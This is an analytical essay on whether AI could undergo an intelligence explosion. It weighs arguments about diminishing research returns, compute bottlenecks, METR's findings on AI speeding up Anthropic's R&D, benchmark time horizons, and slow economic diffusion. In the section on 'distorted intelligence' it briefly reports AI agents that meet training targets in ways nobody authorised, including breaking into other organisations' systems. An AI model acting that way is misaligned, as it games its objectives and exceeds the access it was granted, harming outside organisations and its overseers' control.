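The outcome depends on how effort and difficulty change as the machine becomes more intelligent.

| Design effort | Difficulty | Growth of intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The same amount each year |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | Stays the same | Exponential, perhaps quite slow |
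| Rises in proportion to intelligence | Halves whenever intelligence doubles | Infinite in a finite time |

Bostrom's eighteen-month explosion depends on the assumption in the last row. He based that assumption on Moore's law, supposing that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months while the effort of designing them stayed roughly constant. Thorstad objected that the effort had grown enormously and that capacity is a poor measure of intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

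Bostrom also listed ways a machine might keep finding improvements, such as reading more data and running on faster hardware. Thorstad accepted that these would help for a while, but argued that humanity already has everything in the Library of Congress, so a machine that read it all would not necessarily become superintelligent. Bostrom suggested that one clever software insight might be enough, which Thorstad thought possible but unsupported by evidence.

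I think Thorstad has the better argument, because Good, Chalmers and Bostrom showed that an explosion could happen but not that it was likely. How hard the improvements are is still an open empirical question.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting the fish back. The first fish are easy to catch because they swim near the surface and bite at anything. The remaining fish are deeper and warier, so each takes longer to catch than the last.

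Research has become less productive in several fields. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars that companies spent on research. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Rich countries spent over 60 percent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, but crop yields were growing 15 percent more slowly. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that chip research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law held only because companies put far more people and money into it.

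AI research has also used up some easy ideas, which researchers can discover only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples: removing duplicated text from the web pages used to train models, and finding the right balance between a model's size and the amount of training data.

Thorstad argues that AI researchers would also find good ideas increasingly hard to come by, because the easier ones are found first, whoever is looking. He accepts that machines would have one advantage, since they can absorb large amounts of knowledge quickly, while human scientists have to learn more and more before they can contribute. Walsh adds a related worry, which the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the "complexity brake". As scientists understand a natural system better, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further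 progress.

People who expect an explosion mostly agree that ideas get harder to find, but they expect the number of AI researchers to grow fast enough to make up for it.

### The race between effort and difficulty

In a simple economic model of this race, A is the quality of AI software, measured by how much AI work a given set of chips can do, and S is the research effort to improve it.

growth rate of A = constant × S^λ × A^(−β)

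The exponent λ (lambda) is the return to research effort. If it is 0.7, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by 62 percent rather than 100, because some of the extra researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 1, each time the software doubles in quality, the same effort produces half the growth rate.

If AI does the research, software that is twice as good can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so S rises in step with A, and the growth rate varies as A^(λ − β). Each improvement speeds up the next if λ is larger than β, but progress slows if λ is smaller, even though AI is doing all the work. The table sets β at 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

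| λ | Growth rate after each doubling of A | Time for A to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Falls by 19% | 30 years |
| 1.0 | Stays the same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | Rises by 15% | 6 years |

With λ at 1.2, quality would become infinite after less than eight years, so growth would have to run into some limit before then.

Whether a runaway happens depends on the ratio of λ to β, which can be roughly estimated from the chip figures. From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while the research effort needed to keep this going rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of transistors therefore needed only about 14 percent more effort than the one before, which makes the ratio about 5. If chips could have done their own research, with twice the transistors doing twice the work, chip progress would have accelerated sharply. So an eighteenfold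 fall in productivity, Thorstad's best example of ideas getting harder to find, is compatible with a runaway.

Estimates for AI software are less clear than those for chips. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the ratio in 2025, with 1.2 in the middle. That range is so wide that it allows very different forecasts. Under the table's assumptions, software takes 122 years to improve a thousandfold at a ratio of 0.4, and 14 months at a ratio of 3.6. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) similarly concluded from earlier estimates that returns may be high enough for an explosion, but that the evidence is imperfect and differs from one field to another.

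A forecaster should therefore treat the ratio as about equally likely to be above or below 1. This counts equally against the claim that a runaway is inevitable and the claim that diminishing returns rule it out.

### Waiting for experiments

The model assumes that research needs only researchers. Thorstad disputes this with an argument about bottlenecks. However much engineers speed up parts of an algorithm, the parts they can't speed up limit how fast it runs. The same is true of research. If AI did nine weeks of a ten-week project instantly, the project would still take a week, so it would be only ten times faster.

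A tenfold limit would still allow ten years of progress in one year, which most people would call a runaway. The bottleneck objection therefore depends on a step that takes up a large share of the time, and the best candidate is computing for experiments. AI researchers learn whether an idea works by training models with it, which ties up chips. A laboratory with enough chips for 1,000 experiments a month can't run 10,000, even with ten times as many researchers. The extra researchers can choose better experiments and make fewer mistakes, but eventually they have to wait for chips.

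Whitfill and Wu express this with the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing. If it is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce chips, and an explosion is possible if returns are high enough. If it is below 1, the number of chips limits useful research effort. Progress could then accelerate without limit only if ideas became easier to find as software improved (a negative β). In that case, a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

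Whitfill and Wu's estimates of the elasticity conflict. In data from leading AI companies, researchers and total research computing looked like good substitutes. But when they allowed for the need to test ideas on models close in size to the largest ones, the two hardly substituted for each other at all. A better algorithm reduces the computing each small experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. If the experiments have to grow along with the models, much of that gain disappears.

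People can also be a bottleneck. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, better software lets more AI researchers run on the same chips and automates tasks that only people could do before. If the remaining human tasks are essential, research capacity eventually grows only as fast as the slower of these two effects. Suppose doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers but relieves the shortage of human work only enough to raise research capacity by 32 percent. Even with λ at 1.2 and β at 1, A's growth rate would then fall by 30 percent with each doubling.

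Some evidence so far suggests a bottleneck. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this should have made each researcher more than twice as productive, if the code was as good as before. He expected a smaller increase in the overall pace of research, because research also needs computing power. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

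### Limits, dogs and chess ratings

Thorstad's remaining objections concern how far improvement can go. Moore's law is ending because circuits overheat when too much energy passes through them, because a new chip factory costs billions of dollars, and because the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Thorstad is right that any route to better AI will eventually meet limits like these, but that doesn't show whether they are near. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level thought on very little power. A data centre that uses a billion watts has a lot of room to improve before it reaches that efficiency.

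Thorstad also argues that performance grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling, researchers found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. If the same holds for intelligence, its exponential growth would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

The argument depends on the scale used, as Walsh's point about logarithms suggests. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above another should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, so a program that gains 400 points every few years improves its odds against a fixed opponent tenfold each time. Thorstad invited his critics to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially, and METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete is now growing exponentially. Extra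 computing power can also help without making machines more intelligent, because ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of the same AI researcher.

Walsh doubts that thinking faster helps much. He adapted Vinge's example of a dog that thinks faster but still won't play chess. The example counts against an explosion driven by speed alone if the machines start out too limited to do research. It is weaker against models that already help with AI research, because running them faster gets more of that work done.

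He also asks why human intelligence should be a tipping point, when it is just one point on a scale that runs from cockroaches through mice to people and beyond. I think the tipping point is the ability to do AI research about as well as the people who now do it, because machines would then add substantially to the workforce. That level matters because people currently do the research, not because it is special in nature.

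Some problems will stay hard for any computer. If each extra item in a problem doubles the work of solving it exactly, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items. Walsh admits that this limit mostly concerns the worst cases, and that AI usually relies on methods that give good answers without guaranteeing the best one. The limit would prevent a runaway only if improving AI were one of these hard problems, and nobody has shown that it is.

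Another argument, which Walsh considered one of his strongest, is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to learn tasks. People find it much easier to get better at chess than to get better at learning in general. When Walsh wrote in 2016, speech recognition programs had done nothing to improve their own learning algorithms, and human researchers had made every advance. That described AI well at the time, but it no longer does.

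### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI now speeds up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. The data covered training runs, computing, surveys and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October.

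METR mainly measured progress with a version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused this. It estimated very tentatively that AI's help accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025.

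According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's estimates of how fast Anthropic was improving its models range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace on well-specified tasks, but that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

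In informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model gave a much higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and one person's productivity is different from the company's. Still, the gap between 12 and 1.9 means either that staff were exaggerating or that something other than their own effort, such as computing power for experiments, held the company back.

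AI is mostly an assistant in this work. The staff METR interviewed said research sped up mainly because people used AI, rather than because AI worked alone, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The loop Good described is therefore only partly closed.

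METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no sign that limits on algorithms, training computing, experiment computing or data would seriously slow progress over the next 12 months. That contradicts the computing objection, at least for one year at one company. But METR said it was not confident in this assessment, which had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks. McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. As a company preparing to sell shares, Anthropic might like to look fast, but its chief executive had just called for a slowdown. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development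 amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's public August risk report had understated the acceleration.

The finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one either. Mowshowitz, who thinks an intelligence explosion would probably kill everyone, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

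### Could the acceleration be something else?

Sceptics have offered other explanations for the faster progress. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, which is easier than moving the frontier. This fits the lower figure of 1.4 when other companies are included. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding on training computing counters part of this explanation, but companies are also spending more on staff, data and experiments.

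Another possibility is that AI made a single jump. Late in 2024, companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared progress on four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration on three. Those three best fitted a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as before. Researchers can't repeat the jump, but a steeper trend is what an accelerating technology would produce. Reasoning models also can't easily explain what METR saw, because they arrived before October 2025 and should have raised the earlier rate that METR used for comparison.

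*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, gives a reason why even the steeper trend might not last. Companies train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This used to take a tiny share of their computing. A company that raises that share from 1 percent to 50 percent gets fifty times as much reinforcement learning without buying more chips. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company's total computing. The post therefore predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR is confident that computing was not behind Anthropic's acceleration, which counts against this explanation, at least for the past year, but Anthropic withheld much of the evidence.

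Flaws in the benchmarks may explain the apparent acceleration. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, examined METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a programmer 12 hours. The confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, leaving few with which to find its limit. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. An index built from many benchmarks is less exposed to this problem, but like METR's test it relies on tasks with answers that are easy to check. METR acknowledged this limitation and said that its test may exaggerate the real improvement. Epoch AI found no acceleration on its fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools.

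Naam's strongest evidence comes from work inside AI companies. He calculates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on real tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Benchmarks would suggest tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If he is right, AI still needs a great deal of human direction in the work of improving AI. How soon it could do that research by itself depends partly on how well its skill on checkable problems carries over to messier ones.

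This evidence most weakens Walsh's argument that task ability doesn't help to improve learning, since AI now measurably helps researchers build better AI. It also somewhat weakens Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence. His claim that ideas get harder to find holds up better, because even a large speed-up is compatible with returns too low for a runaway. Suppose λ is 0.7, β is 1, and AI has caused all of Anthropic's acceleration. A 2.5-fold increase in research effort would have been enough to raise the growth rate 1.9 times. If AI then took over the research completely, each further doubling of software quality would cut the growth rate by 19 percent, and after three doublings it would be back to about its level before AI began to help.

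Suppose software quality had been doubling once a year before AI took over. A year after AI took over, the low-return path would have slowed to about 1.4 times the earlier rate, while a path with λ at 1.2 would have sped up to about 2.6 times. After two years the figures would be 1.1 and 4. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to separate the two paths reliably after one year, but it would probably separate them after two.

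## Would superhuman skill in some fields carry over to the rest?

Runaway progress in AI research would first produce machines that are extremely good at AI research. To count as superintelligent, they would also have to surpass people at diagnosing patients, settling lawsuits and running companies. Many sceptics doubt that skill in one field would carry over easily to the others, because they think intelligence is a collection of separate abilities.

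### One ability or many?

The AI researcher François Chollet made an early version of this argument in a 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary. Chollet wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He thought the environment limited human intelligence more than the brain did. In the same year Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made an argument similar to Pinker's, that minds differ along many dimensions. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which few people could do.

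Chollet's argument explains why a brilliant person alone on an island would not invent the computer. It is weaker when applied to models trained on a large part of what people have written, since that training gives them much of human culture. Alexander's reply to Pinker also applies to Kelly's argument, since people are clearly more capable than squirrels overall.

Hanson's version, published on his blog Overcoming Bias in November 2026, avoids these problems because it is about how skills are learned. He notes that people who are good at mathematics tend to learn other hard jobs well, so a nation could sensibly train its students only in mathematics and give the best of them its most important work. But the nation would not get rich by selling mathematical advice, because the world buys very little of it.

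Whether AI can follow the first path depends on why some people are more able than others. Able people may have a few general tricks that help them learn everything faster, in which case an AI that picked up those tricks from mathematics would soon learn most other jobs. Or they may just have better brains, which apply the same huge stock of inherited methods faster and more reliably. An AI would then have to acquire each field's methods separately. Hanson thinks the second explanation is more likely, and he expects that even an explosion in AI's skill at mathematics and code would take decades to spread far through the economy.

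He also points out that programmers' total pay hasn't noticeably risen, though he would expect it to if AI had made them much more productive. This evidence is weak, because the effect on pay depends on how much more software customers would buy. If programmers became twice as productive, the price of software halved and customers bought 50 percent more, programmers' total pay would fall by a quarter.

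### Why code and mathematics advance fastest

Reinforcement learning requires a way to tell which of a model's attempts succeeded. A computer can run a program against a set of tests, or check each step of a formal proof, in seconds and without a person. If one check takes a second, a thousand machines can mark about 86 million attempts a day. There is no such fast, automatic check for a new research direction, whose value may take years to become clear, or for a legal strategy that good lawyers disagree about.

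Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any person within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving let engineers collect better data, but this took over two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people. Organisations also leave much of their knowledge unwritten, so a model may have to learn it separately in each workplace. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the tasks easiest to test are the least like professional work. Sorting legal requests by area of law has a clear right answer, but automating it would change the profession much less than automating the preparation of legal filings.

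Models can also learn by imitation, without having their work checked. Hanson grants that models write essays very well, and attributes this to the enormous amount of human writing they learned from. In any field with plenty of written examples, imitation can probably bring a model close to the level of the people it imitates. Going far beyond them seems to require feedback on whether the new work is any good. On this view, we should expect models to become superhuman at mathematics but only competent at giving management advice.

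### How METR measures progress

The best-known chart of AI progress also relies on tasks that a computer can mark. METR records how long skilled people take to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents and fits a curve that relates each model's chance of success to the time people needed. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually complete tasks several times faster than people do when they succeed.

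*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) applied the method to 13 models and produced the original estimate of a seven-month doubling time. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced the 170 tasks with a set of 228 and remeasured the later models.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
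| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

Measured with the new tasks, the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. At these rates, it would grow by a factor of 3.6, 7 and 17 respectively in a year. The old tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, so "every three to four months" fairly describes the recent pace.

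The measurements at the top of the chart rest on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that progress in 2025 fell between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. METR's new set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only five of their completion times come from timing people, and the rest are estimates. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as thirty-minute ones. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so some of the rapid growth after GPT-4 was easy to achieve. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 was already past this easy range, and the horizon still rose more than fivefold in the nine months between it and Claude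 Opus 4.5, doubling every 3.7 months.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's critics have therefore cast more doubt on the individual horizons than on the trend.

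### Can we extend the chart to real work?

In November 2026 Naam and the commentator Richard Hanania objected to forecasts that extend such charts. Naam argues that any automatically marked test favours clear-cut tasks over messy real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* largely supports this. It compares AI with people who, like new hires, know nothing of the project, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do what an experienced employee does in a day. AI also did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

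Part of the 33-fold gap that Naam found at OpenAI arises because METR timed people who were new to the project, and an expert who knows it may work up to ten times faster. If the rest stayed constant, it would matter little to a long-range forecast, because even the whole gap is only about five doublings, which take 15 to 20 months at the recent pace.

Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports its agents' success rates on real research tasks, which allow a rough check of this claim.

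| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's kind of curve to these four numbers puts the 50 percent horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80 percent horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. This estimate is crude because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the table, but its October figure matches the one Naam reached from more detailed data. At OpenAI, AI has become much more likely to succeed at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The difference matters because a company can't leave an agent unsupervised if it fails one time in five.

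Hanania was answering a critic who had extrapolated from METR's chart and similar measures to conclude that very powerful AI is close. He wrote that people who think of AI as a normal technology look at market indicators, while those who expect limitless wealth or human extinction listen to people in the industry. Sales are a more useful indicator here than share prices because they show whether customers outside software find the models worth paying for.

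The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls extending such charts the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby may double its weight in four months, but an eight-pound baby that kept doing so would weigh a trillion pounds before its thirteenth birthday. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, also argues that current methods probably work best on code and mathematics. He is right that the doubling must stop, but predicting when is hard. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how a Wharton business school team fitted curves to METR's data in early 2026 and forecast a slowdown. The next model released contradicted the forecast.

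### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument about intelligence misses what matters, which is power, the ability to change one's environment. Human brains have barely changed since prehistory, but people can now alter the climate because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is another such tool, so Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who use it, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people.

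Chess is an obvious exception. A grandmaster working with a chess program can hardly do better than play whatever it recommends. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is because chess rewards speed, and that few real tasks are like it. Their argument depends on chess being unusual in this way. If most fields turn out like chess, people working with AI will contribute little except their approval, and they will stay in control only as long as they can understand what they are approving.

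The distinction still helps with forecasting, because superhuman skill at mathematics does not give a model a laboratory, a budget or permission to test a drug.

### Distorted intelligence

The Nobel prize-winning economist Daron Acemoglu thinks AI companies may be building "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence. He argues that intelligence is general-purpose and well adapted to its environment, and that pursuing goals independently isn't enough, since plants and insects do that. Companies train models to meet targets that can't fully specify what people want, so the models meet them in ways nobody authorised. Acemoglu suspects this explains recent cases of AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems. He expects such models to be "a brittle house of cards" that fails more often as people demand more of it.

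The economist Joshua Gans replied that AI can be both. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), he observes that people always choose the goal a model is trained on, and that safety researchers have long worried about very capable systems pursuing badly chosen goals. An agent that breaks into a government website has the wrong goal, but it is also a skilled hacker.

Gans's reply is convincing on the question of danger, since distorted training doesn't make a model weak. It is less convincing on whether AI's skills will carry over to other fields. If companies train models on whatever they can measure, high scores are little evidence of how well the models will do jobs in which nobody can measure success. Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) in June that AI was not yet good at hard tasks, and that very large productivity gains from automation would require something close to artificial general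 intelligence. Since then, AI has clearly become good at hard tasks in mathematics.

### The case for carry-over

Proponents of the many-dimensions argument have to explain why one method has reached so many fields so quickly. Engineers used to write separate programs to translate text, answer legal questions, write code and prove theorems. Models trained first to predict text and then by reinforcement learning now do all of these. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that each advance in AI methods has reduced the effort needed to make a computer do something new, but they say this hasn't held for important tasks that engineers can't simulate safely.

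METR also found that time horizons in other fields grow exponentially at similar rates, though from very different starting points. Suppose AI's horizon in some field is a hundred times shorter than in code, or 6.6 doublings behind. If it doubles every four months, it will reach code's present level in a little over two years. If it doubles every sixteen months, it will take nearly nine years. METR's result supports the shorter estimate, though probably only for fields in which METR could devise tests.

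The list of things AI supposedly can't do, which included simple sums in 2022, also keeps shrinking. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz warns that AI will gain abilities nobody considered in advance, so any fixed list of what it will do rests on "a bad premise". Sceptics can reply that each test AI passes turns out to have measured less than people hoped. Language models can arguably pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, yet they haven't replaced most office workers. Both points seem right, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on any single task staying out of AI's reach, or to assume that AI can do a job because it has passed a test for it.

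### Tests outside code and mathematics

Research judgement is the best place to look for carry-over, because the speed of AI research depends on it. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, which suggests that their research judgement is lagging but still improving.

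OpenAI's figures are harder to reconcile with a simple division between code and everything else. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports how often agents finish different kinds of work without human help.

| Work at OpenAI | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Writing software to run finished models | 25% |

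If ease of checking were the only factor, software would not come last. Communication tasks may be shorter, or readers may accept a mediocre memo, whereas a faulty program would break. Still, communication and analysis make up much of ordinary office work, and agents already do most of these tasks successfully in at least one company that builds AI. To show that this holds for office work generally, they would have to do as well in companies that don't.

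Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because chance limits how well anyone can do. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. The Forecasting Research Institute scores models and superforecasters on the same questions. In October 2025 the superforecasters were still ahead, though the trend suggested that models would catch up around the end of 2026. Models could catch up without contradicting their forecasting prediction, but a large and lasting lead would refute it.

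Skill in other fields is hardest to carry over to robotics, because a model can't learn to handle objects from text alone. Some researchers hope that simulated physics will provide the automatic checking that made code and mathematics so easy to train on, but Hanson sees only limited gains so far. A robot that reliably did ordinary chores in homes it had never seen, with little extra training for each, would be convincing evidence of carry-over.

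Evidence about AI's judgement will probably come more slowly than evidence about its coding, because people have to mark the judgement tasks. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks without automatic checks to remain hard to establish.

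## Why might very capable AI spread slowly?

Even if AI came to match people at diagnosis, legal work and management, hospitals, law firms and companies would still have to buy it, learn to trust it and rearrange their work around it. Economists call this process diffusion, and it took decades for earlier technologies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect it to take decades for AI too, for reasons they give in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Most of their argument, which is about how fast AI changes the economy, would hold even if models kept improving at their present rate.

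### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology, like electricity and the internet. They expect it to change society in much the way that other powerful technologies have, and they deny that it resembles a new species. They mean this as a description of today's AI and a prediction about the foreseeable future. They also mean it as advice, because they think people can and should keep control of AI as they do of other tools.

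The word "normal" confused many readers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they had not meant "mundane" or "predictable". Most observers were surprised, for example, when chatbots fed some users' delusions. The journalist Derek Thompson, summarising their view, notes that bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and early safety disasters are all normal for a new technology, so none of these would count against their view. It even allows for a fundamental break, provided the break takes decades.

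Narayanan and Kapoor also don't predict that AI will stop improving. Interest in the essay surged in August 2025 after GPT-5 disappointed many users. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they called the surge strange, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if models improve rapidly. By the same reasoning, they said, a breakthrough in AI shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, and only rapid economic change should. This makes their view hard to test in its early years.

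### Four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new method to its effects on society into four stages, each with its own speed. Narayanan's slides on their Knight First Amendment Institute essay give an example and a measure for each stage.

| Stage | AI example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
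| Product | An AI code editor | Trials of how much the product helps people | Unreliability, and the work of fitting AI to real tasks |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | The time users need to learn, and safety concerns |
| Adaptation | Highly personalised products | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and social norms |

Most news about AI concerns the first stage, but explosive growth would have to show up in the last. Even the early stages can be far apart. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing a model automatically. This supports the distinction between a model and a product, but it also shows that a company can sometimes remove a barrier to use quickly by redesigning its software.

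### What factories had to change

Electrification is Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Managers had to place machines within reach of the shaft, and the whole shaft had to turn even if only one machine was in use.

At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. The blogger curious-abhinav explains in *AI's three stage revolution* that this barely raised productivity, because energy was a small part of production costs. If power made up 4 percent of a factory's costs and the motor halved it, total costs fell by only 2 percent. Owners then used several motors, each driving a group of machines. Eventually each machine had its own motor, so managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, put up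 lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, adds that factories needed retrained workers and new labour laws.

Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. According to a summary by the blogger Buteau, the economic historian Paul David found that electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not reach half until about 1920, almost forty years after Edison's station opened. Between 1919 and 1929, annual growth in total factor productivity rose by five percentage points, which David linked to the spread of smaller motors through the factory. Five extra points a year for ten years would raise output from the same labour and capital by about 60 percent.

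A slow start is therefore compatible with a large payoff, but it doesn't guarantee one. Krugman thinks electrification is a good comparison, but he gives equal weight to the boom after the Second World War, which radical new technologies did not drive, and to the disappointingly short boom from computers and the internet. Some causes of past delays don't apply to AI. Electrification had to wait for power stations and cables, and many owners of working steam engines had no reason to scrap them. A company usually needs only an internet connection to use an AI model.

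### Four speed limits

Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor think several other causes of delay do apply. One is reliability, which Narayanan distinguishes from ability. Suppose two AI agents each process 70 percent of a company's 1,000 daily invoices correctly, so a benchmark would score them both at 70 percent. The first always succeeds on the same kinds of invoice, so the company can give it those 700 and stop checking them. The second fails unpredictably on any kind, so someone has to check all 1,000.

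Narayanan's team at Princeton measured how consistently agents succeed, how well they handle small changes, whether they detect their own failures, and how much damage those failures do. The team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. This fits OpenAI's figures for 2026, in which agents became much more likely to finish long tasks but hardly more dependable on short ones. Narayanan concludes that, for now, companies can build an agent that is any two of general-purpose, fully automated and safe for high-stakes work, but not all three.

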